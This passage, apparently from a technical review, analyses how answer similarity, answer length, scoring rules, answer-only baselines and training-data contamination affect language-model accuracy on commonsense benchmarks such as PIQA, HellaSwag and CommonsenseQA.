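Similarity between the candidate answers is different from answer overlap, which means that the correct answer to a test question is also an answer to a training question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured answer overlap on three tests of factual knowledge that give models no options to choose from. Depending on the test, between 57.9% and 71.7% of the test answers also occurred in that test's training set. The researchers also checked 1,000 questions from each test by hand and found that between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer among the training questions.

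The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of these tests, Natural Questions. FiD looks up Wikipedia articles before it answers, while T5-11B and BART rely on what they learned in training. The last row shows the result for a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| Model | All questions | Question in training set | Only answer in training set | Neither |
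|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than the copying program and almost never produced a correct answer that was missing from the training set. These models had trained on each test's training questions, so their scores are not zero-shot.

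One could make the same comparison for adaptation data by counting how many correct answers in CommonsenseQA are also correct answers to artificial questions. The number is probably high, because both sets of questions take their answers from ConceptNet. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this overlap, and answer similarity gives no information about it.

### Accuracy by similarity quartile

The table shows accuracy on PIQA in percent. The adapted RoBERTa-large trained on 5% of the artificial questions and the adapted T5-3b on 33%.

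| | Least similar | Second quartile | Third quartile | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, unadapted | 53.6 | 63.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa, adapted | 60.3 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa, gain in points | 6.7 | 8.5 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| T5-3b, unadapted | 48.8 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| T5-3b, adapted | 67.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| T5-3b, gain in points | 18.5 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 30.9 |

The original table labels its columns 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% but does not indicate which end has the more similar answers. The order here is based on the paper's remark that unadapted RoBERTa and the two adapted models do about equally well on questions with similar answers. This fits the 100% column, where their scores are within 2 points of one another, better than the 25% column, where they are almost 14 points apart. Bisk and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained RoBERTa on PIQA's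 own questions and found that its accuracy was somewhat lower when turning one answer into the other took more edits.

Zhang and colleagues also write that adaptation improved RoBERTa by nearly 10 points on the most dissimilar questions, but the gain in their table is 6.7 points. The only gain close to 10 points is 9.6, in the second quartile after training on 1% of the data.

Adaptation raised RoBERTa's accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the two less similar quartiles and 2.1 in the two more similar ones. Under the assumptions used earlier for sampling error, a difference of about 4 points between halves would be unlikely to arise by chance, so this one is probably real. At all six sample sizes, RoBERTa also improved on the least similar answers (by 2.0 to 6.7 points) and got worse on the most similar ones (by 0.5 to 6.1 points). However, these six comparisons use the same questions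 and the same unadapted scores, so they are not independent.

T5-3b, by contrast, gained least from adaptation on the least similar answers and most on the most similar ones. This doesn't refute the RoBERTa result, because unadapted T5-3b scored at about chance in every quartile and had to learn the answer format first. But the paper's general claim that synthetic data is most effective for dissimilar answers rests on one model. For T5-3b, the authors instead cite its lead over RoBERTa after adaptation, which shrinks from 7.0 points on the least similar answers to 2.0 on the most similar. As with domain overlap, this lead does not show where adaptation helped.

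### Practice with dissimilar answers

Zhang and colleagues find RoBERTa's pattern intuitive because nearly all of the artificial questions have candidates with no words in common. Training on them gives a model practice at choosing between unrelated phrases, such as "mental ward" and "patient", but almost none at choosing between similar answers, such as two ways to make a taco that differ only in "into" and "onto". On this account, the gain appears on test questions that resemble the training questions.

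If this account is right, training RoBERTa on artificial questions whose candidate answers differ by one word should instead improve its accuracy most on the PIQA questions with similar answers.

In the nearest experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced their random distractors with ones closer in meaning to the correct answer, but limited the closeness to avoid paraphrases. RoBERTa's overall accuracy on PIQA hardly changed, rising from 72.1% to 72.6% with the ATOMIC questions and from 72.0% to 72.7% with the others. This doesn't test the prediction, because distractors close in meaning to the answer need not share words with it, as "hot" and "cold" show, and a gain in one quartile could offset a loss in another, leaving the overall score unchanged.

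#### Room for improvement

RoBERTa had less room to improve on questions with the most similar answers. It scored 80.9% on them before adaptation, higher than the 79.2% that Bisk and colleagues report over all questions for a RoBERTa trained on PIQA. On questions with the least similar answers it scored 53.6%, not clearly better than guessing.

If adaptation corrected the same share of errors in every quartile, that share would have to be about 15% to match the overall gain.

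| | Least similar | Second quartile | Third quartile | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before adaptation | 46.4% | 36.1% | 28.1% | 19.1% |
| Expected gain in points | 6.9 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Actual gain in points | 6.7 | 8.5 | 4.6 | −0.5 |

The actual gains differ from the expected ones by at most 3.3 points, which is within sampling error for a single quartile. The results with 5% of the data are therefore compatible with adaptation that is unrelated to answer similarity and helps more where there are more errors. Accuracy on these questions can exceed 80.9%, since T5-3b reached 84.3% after training on half of the data.

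Training on all of the artificial questions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the most similar answers from 80.9% to 74.8%, or about 28 fewer correct answers, while its accuracy on the least similar answers rose from 53.6% to 55.6%. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain this loss, because it can only prevent gains. Zhang and colleagues' account explains it better, because long training on unrelated phrases might weaken a model's attention to single words. But too much training could also damage a model's answers at random, which would lower accuracy most in the quartile with the most similar answers, where the model had the most correct answers to lose. T5-3b still scored 84.1% on these questions after training on the full set, so the artificial questions do not always cause a loss.

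### How shared words affect the score

Likelihood scoring may make similar answers easier to compare. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that an answer's raw score depends partly on how likely the answer is regardless of the question. If two answers are nearly identical, most of this bias is the same for both and cancels out when their scores are compared.

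Linguists test a model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that such pairs control for length and word frequency. In their example of an unmatched pair, a model may well give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", even though the first is ungrammatical, because "Cordelia" is a rare name. In tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, they confirmed that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not matched. Two unrelated answers to a PIQA question are also unmatched, since they can differ in length and word frequency.

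To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose that two answers have ten words each, and that every word found in only one of them shifts the comparison by a random amount unrelated to the question. There are two such words if the answers differ by one word and twenty if they have no words in common, so the standard deviation of the total shift is √10, or about 3.2, times as large in the second case as in the first. The extra words may also contain more clues to the right answer, so dissimilar answers aren't necessarily harder overall.

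The words that two answers share can still affect the result, as "tie" did in the pillow example. WinoGrande depends entirely on this effect because, as *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, notes, the scored text is identical for both options and only the text before it varies. Comparing the options cancels out how common the shared words are in general, but not how well they fit with the word that differs. For RoBERTa, which uses the text on both sides of a word, even shared words that come before the difference can affect the result.

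This could explain why unadapted RoBERTa does so badly on dissimilar answers and why adaptation helps there. The margin loss rewards a model for scoring the correct phrase above others that may be more common, so the model may learn to give less weight to how common a phrase is. This would help mostly on questions where phrase frequency had misled the model before. The gain would then come from corrected scoring rather than from the benchmark questions' resemblance to the artificial ones.

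A cheap test is available that needs no training. Qian and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts the log probability of the answer without the question:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer).

A researcher could apply an equivalent correction to unadapted RoBERTa. If its accuracy on the least similar answers rose from 53.6% to around 60%, scoring could explain much of the gain from adaptation on those answers. If it did not rise, practice or new knowledge would become more likely explanations.

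Dissimilar answers may also be harder for reasons unrelated to scoring. Some PIQA questions offer two different methods that could both work, one of which is just more convenient. People also seem to find similar answers easier to compare. Bisk and colleagues gave the workers who checked their questions a button that highlighted the differences between the answers, and the workers became substantially faster and more accurate with it. Bisk and colleagues do not report how human accuracy varies with answer similarity.

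However, questions with similarly worded answers are not always easy. The RoBERTa model trained on PIQA did little better than guessing when the answers differed by a word such as "before", "after", "top" or "bottom", but scored about 90% when they differed by "spoon".

### The connection with length

Changing one word has a much smaller effect on the similarity of long answers than of short ones. If two answers have n different tokens each and differ in k of them, their similarity is

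(n − k) / (n + k).

| Tokens in each answer | Similarity with one changed token |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 10 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 20 | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| 40 | 39/41 = 0.95 |

A pair of two-token answers that differ in one token is as similar as a pair of twenty-token answers that differ in ten. The quartile with the most similar answers therefore cannot contain very short pairs unless they are identical, and it probably contains many long ones. Unadapted RoBERTa does best on the PIQA questions with the longest answers, so answer length may partly explain its 80.9% accuracy.

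A difference in length between the two answers also limits their similarity. If one has ten distinct tokens and the other twenty, their similarity cannot exceed 0.5, even if the longer answer contains every token of the shorter one. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of the same kind in more than 100 languages, asked contributors to make the two solutions as similar as possible and, where it had enough questions, removed pairs that differed in length by more than the equivalent of 25 English characters. This should make the scores less sensitive to how common each phrase is, but it also leaves less variation in similarity to study.

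The measure also depends on where the question ends and the answer begins. If the taco question included the words "put seasoned beef, cheese, and lettuce", the answers would be "onto the hard shell" and "into the hard shell". Their similarity would fall from 0.82 to 0.60, although a model that reads from left to right would prefer the same answer by the same ratio. In WinoGrande, an extreme case, options such as "Robert" and "Samuel" have a similarity of 0, but the completed sentences differ only in that name.

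Answer similarity also complicates the comparison between benchmarks. RoBERTa gained most on CommonsenseQA, whose very short answers seldom share a word, and least on WinoGrande, whose completed sentences are almost identical. The gains that seem to come from a shared knowledge graph could therefore come partly from dissimilar answers. The experiments that changed the graph but kept the same test do not have this problem, because the answers stayed the same.

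Zhang and colleagues sorted the PIQA questions by answer similarity and answer length separately. Separating the effects of the two would require sorting by both at once, for instance by comparing similar and dissimilar answers among questions whose answers are about the same length. Splitting the 1,838 questions at the median of each property would give four groups of about 460 if the properties were unrelated. Because they are related, the groups with short, similar answers and long, dissimilar answers would be smaller and their results less certain.

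The edit counts from Bisk and colleagues are a partial check, because they depend on length in the opposite way. Long answers have room for more edits, so if accuracy rose with length and wording made no difference, accuracy should rise with the number of edits, but Bisk and colleagues found that it fell somewhat. Similarity therefore probably has some connection with accuracy apart from length, at least for a RoBERTa trained on PIQA's own questions.

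## Answer length, and what the answers reveal without the question

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that adaptation works best on questions with short answers. As with their result for dissimilar answers, they attribute this to the artificial questions, most of which have short answers. RoBERTa's results on PIQA do not support this conclusion. But length does affect zero-shot scores through the rule that turns a model's probabilities into a choice. That rule also determines how much a model can gain from answers that look right even without the question.

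Answer length is the total number of tokens in a question's candidate answers. (Read literally, the study's formula counts a token repeated within a candidate only once, because it treats each candidate as a set of tokens.) This total doesn't indicate whether the right answer is longer than the wrong one. The two ten-word pillow answers have a length of 20, and so would a five-word answer paired with a fifteen-word one, whichever was correct.

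### Accuracy by length quartile

The table shows accuracy on PIQA in percent, with the same models and amounts of adaptation data as in the similarity table.

| | Shortest | Second quartile | Third quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, unadapted | 63.0 | 66.3 | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, adapted | 66.7 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa, gain in points | 3.7 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| T5-3b, unadapted | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
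| T5-3b, adapted | 73.4 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| T5-3b, gain in points | 23.3 | 24.4 | 27.7 | 31.1 |

Adaptation raised RoBERTa's accuracy by an average of 2.9 points on the shorter half of the questions and 6.9 on the longer half, the opposite of the claim in the study's abstract. The gain was larger on the longest answers than on the shortest, even though RoBERTa was already more accurate on the longest. Adaptation removed 28% of its errors on the longest answers and 10% on the shortest.

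That does not establish a rule in favour of long answers either. A 4-point difference between halves is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce, and which half scores higher changes with the amount of adaptation data.

| Share of artificial questions used | RoBERTa's gain, shorter half | RoBERTa's gain, longer half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
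| 33% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 100% | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The claim about short answers seems to come from comparing the two adapted models. T5-3b leads RoBERTa by 6.7 points on the shortest answers and trails it by 1.5 on the longest. As with domain overlap and answer similarity, this lead does not show where adaptation helped. T5-3b's gain from adaptation was largest on the longest answers at all six sample sizes, although part of that gain came from learning the answer format.

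In Zhang and colleagues' table, T5-3b scored highest on the shortest answers with 33% of the artificial questions and on the longest answers with 50%. In their appendix, they describe nearly the reverse, saying that the model can use the most data on short answers and does best with less data on long ones.

Comparing benchmarks does not rescue the claim. RoBERTa gained most on CommonsenseQA and least on WinoGrande, and both have very short answers.

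Most of the connection between length and accuracy was present before adaptation. Unadapted RoBERTa scored 11 points higher on the longest answers than it averaged on the rest. Long answers tend to share more of their words, which may account for some of this. They may also contain more evidence of whether they are plausible, so a model can tell good answers from bad ones without relying much on the question.

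### How scoring rules favour long or short answers

Each extra token lowers an answer's summed log probability, so a program that ranks answers by the sum tends to prefer short ones.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this penalty but tends to favor long answers instead. The first words of an answer are the hardest to predict, and later words become easier as the context grows, so a long answer usually has a better average. Li and colleagues found this pattern to varying degrees on PIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande. It did not distort their overall results, because right and wrong answers had the same average length. Always choosing the longest answer did about as well as guessing.

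On HellaSwag, a length bias can matter for individual questions even if it gives no overall advantage. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that Llama 3.2 1B, scored by the average, chose correctly 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. The right ending is the longest in 23% of the questions, close to the 25% expected by chance, so a preference for long endings helps on about a quarter of the questions and hurts on many of the others.

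#### One question, three winners

A third rule, the correction from the previous section, subtracts the answer's log probability without the question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for it with a CommonsenseQA question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "puddle", "coffee cup" and "whirlpool bath". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

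| | Puddle | Coffee cup | Whirlpool bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Second word, given the first | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| Summed log probability | **−6.2** | −7.6 | −10.4 |
| Average per token | −6.2 | **−3.8** | −5.2 |
| Probability without the question | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| Probability with the question ÷ without it | 4 | 1.25 | **30** |

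The three scoring methods use the same model probabilities but pick different answers. The sum picks the puddle, which is short and fairly common. The average picks the coffee cup, because "cup" is easy to predict after "coffee" and raises the average. The correction picks the whirlpool bath, a rare phrase that the question makes 30 times as probable.

Some programs divide by the number of characters instead of tokens, and the result can then depend on whether the count includes the space before each answer. In this example, the coffee cup scores higher than the whirlpool bath (−0.691 to −0.694) with the space included, and leaving it out reverses the order. The evaluation standard *OLMES* specifies that the space counts.

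#### The correction for prior probability

Holtzman and colleagues argue that raw probability is misleading because different wordings of the same idea compete for it. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not among the options, and leave little for the correct option, "whirlpool bath". They measure an answer's probability without the question by placing it after a short prompt that suits the kind of test, such as "the answer is:", because a model's estimate with no context at all is unreliable. The developers of GPT-3 had already used a similar correction on three tests, and Holtzman and colleagues compared it systematically with the other rules.

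Bayes' rule gives another way to read the correction. Leaving the short prompt aside,

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer) = log P(question | answer) − log P(question).

The last term is the same for every option, so the corrected score selects the answer that makes the question most probable. Holtzman and colleagues tested this interpretation on COPA by reversing its questions. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", and the model scored only "the bar closed", which is the same for both options. All three rules then gave identical results, as they do on WinoGrande.

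They conclude that the uncorrected rules do worse mainly because wordings compete with each other. The evidence is mixed. If competition were the main problem, the summed probability should do better on the reversed questions, where the options no longer compete. It did better for four of the eight model sizes, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest. Its average across all eight rose by less than a point, whereas the correction raised the average on the original questions by about 3 points.

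*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot affect the choice if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, all other wordings together have 0.1. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of the second option, the first would still win. This condition is rarely met when a program scores long answers separately, because nearly all of the probability then lies outside the options.

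#### When the correction helps

The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent. The second column gives its accuracy when it ranked the answers after the short prompt, without the question. OpenBookQA tests school science.

| Test | Guessing | Without the question | Sum | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
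| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the answers the model rated most probable without the question were usually wrong, so subtracting that preference helped. On HellaSwag, the preferred ending was right far more often than chance, so subtracting the preference removed a useful clue. COPA fits this pattern less well, because subtracting the preference helped even though the preferred answer was right slightly more often than chance.

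On CommonsenseQA, replacing the average with the correction raised the accuracy of the four GPT-3 models by 7 to 11 points without any training. Adaptation raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the same test by 21 points, starting from a score that also uses an average. Part of RoBERTa's gain could come from learning to discount common phrases, though the models differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Current practice

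*OLMES* sets a scoring rule for each benchmark, based largely on tests with 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent. Each prompt included five solved examples, so the scores are not zero-shot.

| Test | Sum | Per token | Per character | Corrected | Rule in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character |
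| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | Per character |
| SocialIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | Per character |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | Corrected |

On HellaSwag, dividing each answer's total log-probability by its number of characters, instead of using the total itself, raises accuracy by 17 points. The choice among the three corpora that Kim and colleagues used for their largest models changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Comparing corpora is still valid if every model is scored by the same rule.

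The standard mostly adopts whichever rule gives the highest scores. It avoids the correction, which requires extra computation, unless there is a strong reason to use it. This makes the results reproducible, but it also means that scores on HellaSwag and PIQA include whatever the model gains from answers that are probable even without the question.

Length matters much less on PIQA, where the three uncorrected rules differ by less than a point. This may be because the right answer is the longer one in 24% of questions and the shorter one in 30%, according to the audit by Chizhov and colleagues. The other 46% presumably have answers of equal length. Always choosing the shorter answer, and guessing when they tie, would give about 53% accuracy. A general preference for long or short answers therefore cannot explain why unadapted RoBERTa did so much better on the questions with the longest answers.

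The correction, on the other hand, lowered the models' accuracy on PIQA by about 13 points, nearly half of their accuracy above chance, and all 15 did worse. This makes one explanation from the previous section less likely, that adaptation helped RoBERTa with dissimilar PIQA answers by teaching it to ignore how common a phrase is. If that were so, a direct correction should help other models on PIQA too. The correction might still help on the dissimilar quartile alone, but nobody has reported its effect there.

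These problems diminish as models improve. The standard also requires a second test in which the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter, so answer length no longer directly affects the score. The better of the two results counts. Weak models do no better than guessing in that format, but Llama 3 70B scored 91.6% on PIQA that way, compared with 83.1% when the program scored each answer separately.

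### Hiding the question

An answer-only baseline measures how often a model can pick the correct answer without seeing the question. The model scores each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. If the answers alone contained no clues about which one is correct, accuracy would be close to chance.

Li and colleagues ran this test on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, using the average per token. The last column shows how much of the model's accuracy above chance remained when it could not use the question.

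| Test | Guessing | Answer only | With the question | Difference in points | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 | 59% |
| SocialIQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 | 18% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 | 4% |

The difference in points between Gopher's scores with and without the question can be misleading by itself. It is fairly small on PIQA because the answers alone reveal a great deal about which one is correct. On SocialIQA the answers alone reveal almost nothing, and the difference is fairly small because Gopher did poorly even with the question. HellaSwag has the largest difference of the four benchmarks and also a high answer-only score.

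As models grew from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, PIQA accuracy rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 points without it. Much of the apparent progress on PIQA is therefore progress at recognising good answers without seeing the question. On WinoGrande, accuracy with the question rose by nearly 20 points, while accuracy without it stayed close to 50%.

#### Newer models

Chizhov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Without the question, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on PIQA fell from 86.4% to 77.1%, so it kept 74% of its accuracy above chance, almost the same share as Gopher. On the English part of *Global PIQA*, which was meant to make the two solutions as similar as possible, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 79.7%. That part has just 100 questions, but the result gives no sign that similar answers prevent the problem. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell to chance, but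 it was only 58.9% with the question.

Replacing the question with meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum"), instead of leaving it blank, lowered Gemma's PIQA score by almost 6 points, to 71.4%. On HellaSwag, the filler lowered the score by a further 12 points. An answer-only score is therefore an estimate that depends on the test's design, like the zero-shot score it is meant to check.

Their main study tested ten models on HellaSwag. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the question, and the researchers conclude that the question plays no decisive role in those cases. The figure doesn't establish this, because a model can use the question and still choose the same answer. For OLMo 2 32B, 74% of the choices stayed the same, yet including the question raised accuracy from about 65% to 87%, which eliminated more than 60% of the model's errors.

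They also found that all ten models answered the same 18% of HellaSwag questions correctly without the question. Ten independent guessers would all be right on about one question in a million. At least one model was right on 75% of the questions, which is less impressive because at least one of ten guessers would be right on 94%.

#### Why HellaSwag's endings give themselves away

People wrote HellaSwag's right endings, and an early language model generated the wrong ones. One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation questions, it found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings.

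Most of that contrast arises because each set contains three endings. If the errors were independent, a rate of about 32% per wrong ending would produce 68.6%. The wrong endings do seem to contain modestly more errors.

Gemini also classified 85.1% of the questions as having at least one wrong ending that made no sense in any context. This figure is less certain because two people who checked 100 of the questions agreed with each other on this point only 40% of the time.

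### What an answer-only score can prove

If a model scores well when it sees only the answers, random guessing is the wrong baseline, and the right and wrong answers must differ in some way that the model can detect. For example, if it gets 73% on PIQA without the question and 80% with it, only the 7-point gain is direct evidence that it can match a solution to a goal.

An answer-only score does not prove that the difference between right and wrong answers is superficial, because it counts successes based on common sense and on word cues equally. In the pillow question, someone who saw only the two answers could still reject the one about blowing into a tin can and tying it, because cans do not inflate and are hard to tie. This takes physical common sense, and knowing that the goal is to make a pillow adds little. Noticing the repeated "vinyl" in HellaSwag requires no such knowledge.

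Giving people the same test would help distinguish these explanations. If people also scored around 73% on PIQA without the goals, the answers themselves would contain much of the relevant information. If they scored near 50%, the model would be using patterns that people miss or consider irrelevant. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chizhov and colleagues report such a human score.

A high score also has several possible explanations. The model may have learned which procedures work, which phrases are common, or the test items themselves. An answer's probability without the question partly reflects how often similar text occurs in the pretraining corpus, so the answer-only results suggest that the PIQA answer with more similar text in the corpus may often be the right one. Ruzzetti and colleagues don't report how often it is.

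A score near chance without the question rules out clues within the answers, but it doesn't show that a model understands the question. The model could still rely on shallow associations between words in the question and words in an answer, like those WinoGrande's filtering was meant to remove.

Comparing RoBERTa's answer-only scores before and after training on the artificial questions would help show what adaptation improved. Zhang and colleagues mention that answers alone can produce high accuracy on some tests, but they do not report this comparison. If the answer-only score on PIQA rose by about 5 points, as the full score did, adaptation would mainly have improved RoBERTa's judgement of answers on their own. If it stayed the same, the gain would have to come from using the question and answer together.

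## Copies and near-copies of test questions in training data

A corpus can contain nearly every word of a test without containing any of its questions. When Kim and colleagues searched samples of their corpora for any run of 13 words from a SocialIQA question, at most 0.01% of the questions had a match. Models trained on the corpora with the better word match scored higher on SocialIQA, and copied questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

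Contamination comes in degrees. The training data may contain a test question and its answer word for word, a long run of words from the question, or the same problem in different words. Looser matches are harder to detect, and it is less clear that they should count as contamination.

### Exact copies

Copies can get into training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its model was trained on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The developers' program selected data by label, and GPQA's only set of questions has the default label "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout that phase of training and saw no sudden jump.

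When the training data is not public, researchers can look for copied test questions in a model's output. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let the models keep writing after they had answered. The researchers counted any other test question as leaked if a model wrote it out in full, with its options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, in one case continuing through the test in its original order. The other three models reproduced no complete OpenBookQA questions, and none of the four reproduced a complete question from HellaSwag or PIQA.

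HellaSwag and PIQA may still have been in the training data despite these zeros, since a model can train on a question without reciting it under this prompt. The method can also produce false positives. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but Qin and colleagues advise against treating this as leakage. Many WinoGrande sentences come in pairs, so a model that has just read about the surgeon who "always got the easier cases" can write the version with "harder" and the opposite answer without having seen it in training.

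### Shared word sequences

Researchers with access to a corpus can search it directly. They usually look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that occur in both a test question and the corpus.

The pillow question followed by its correct answer is 14 words long: "Make an outdoor pillow blow into a trash bag and tie with rubber band". Suppose a web page about canoeing includes this advice for keeping clothes dry: "blow into a trash bag and tie with string". The two texts share the eight words from "blow" to "with".

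A search for runs of eight words finds this match, which covers 8 of the question's 14 words, or 57%. The pillow question therefore counts as contaminated if the rule is to flag questions with more than half of their words in matching runs, but as clean if the threshold is 60%. A search for runs of 13 words finds nothing on the canoeing page, because a page would have to contain almost the whole question to match.

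The canoeing page does not mention pillows, so few people would call it a copy of the question. The page could still help a model choose the right answer by making that answer's wording more probable.

### Estimated performance gain

To judge whether the matches matter, researchers compare accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the questions that the search did not flag, known as the clean part. The developers of GPT-3 already made this comparison. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the result the estimated performance gain:

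estimated gain = accuracy on all questions − accuracy on clean questions.

Suppose a search flags 550 of a test's 1,000 questions. A model answers 473 of the flagged questions correctly (86%) and 324 of the 450 clean ones (72%). Its overall accuracy is 79.7%, so the estimated gain from overlap is 79.7 − 72 = 7.7 points. This equals the flagged share times the difference in accuracy between flagged and clean questions (0.55 × 14 = 7.7).

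The estimated gain, despite its name, does not show that the matching text caused the higher accuracy. Flagged questions may be about common tasks that many web pages describe, and such questions could be easier for any model, or for people.

The measure can also miss a serious leak. ERNIE answered 98.6% of OpenBookQA's 500 questions correctly. The published figures imply that it correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions it had not reproduced (97.3%). The estimated gain is only 1.3 points, even though the model had evidently trained on the test. Those 73 questions were probably in its training data too, which would leave no clean questions to compare with.

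Qin and colleagues instead count every reproduced question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The model might have answered many of those questions correctly without having trained on them, so 14.2% is a lower limit on its ability.

### Two searches, two answers

Meta applied the n-gram method to Llama 3 with runs of eight tokens. It counted a question as contaminated if a large enough share of the question's tokens fell in runs that appeared in the pretraining corpus. Meta set this threshold for each test at the value that gave the largest statistically significant gain. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million sampled documents from each of four open corpora and flagged any question with a matching run of 13 words. The table gives Meta's estimated gain for the largest Llama 3 model and the highest share of matches that Kim and colleagues found in any one corpus.

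| Test | Flagged by Meta | Estimated gain in points | Flagged by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 | 0.29% |
| SocialIQA | 63% | 2.6 | 0.01% |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.1 | 0.12% |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.6 | 0.00% |
| WinoGrande | 6% | −0.2 | Not searched |

Several differences between the methods contribute to the gap. Eight tokens are often only about six words, less than half the length that the other search required. Meta also searched much more text. But size alone probably does not explain the gap, because *FLUX* (2026) reports that a search of about 62 million documents for exact and near-exact matches found only 82 HellaSwag questions and 8 PIQA questions.

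The definition also caps the estimated gain from contamination at the share of questions flagged, so a search that flags 0.12% of PIQA can yield an estimate of at most 0.12 points. When Kim and colleagues left out the flagged questions and rescored their models, the benefit of selecting documents by UCE changed by at most 0.05 points.

Both results can be correct, because near-verbatim copies of HellaSwag and PIQA questions seem to be rare in the open corpora, while shorter phrases from most of these questions occur in a very large corpus. Llama 3 does better on the questions with more of those phrases. SocialIQA has a larger share of flagged questions, but Llama 3 gains far less from them, so the share alone is a poor predictor of the effect on the score.

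### Choosing a measure

Singh and colleagues propose choosing between definitions by their results. On their view, a good measure flags the questions on which a model actually has an advantage. They compared four measures on 13 tests, using seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families:

- the share of a question's tokens that fall in matching runs
- the share of its runs that match
- the share of tokens in matching runs when the search can tolerate a few differing tokens
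- the share of tokens in the single longest match

For each measure, they chose the threshold at which the estimated gain was largest relative to its standard error. They calculated the standard error as σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on the full test and N is the number of clean questions. In the example with 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 7.7-point gain is about four times as large.

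The longest match worked best overall, giving a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and test, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures. One long match is more likely to come from a copy of the question than several short matches, which can come from unrelated pages. Searching only for runs longer than eight tokens missed many questions on which the models had an advantage, which suggests that a 13-word search underestimates the problem.

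The exceptions were HellaSwag and PIQA, where the longest match did slightly worse than the measures that combine all matches. Singh and colleagues suspect that likelihood scoring explains this. Any phrase in the correct answer that also occurs in the corpus can make that answer more probable, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated page. They doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

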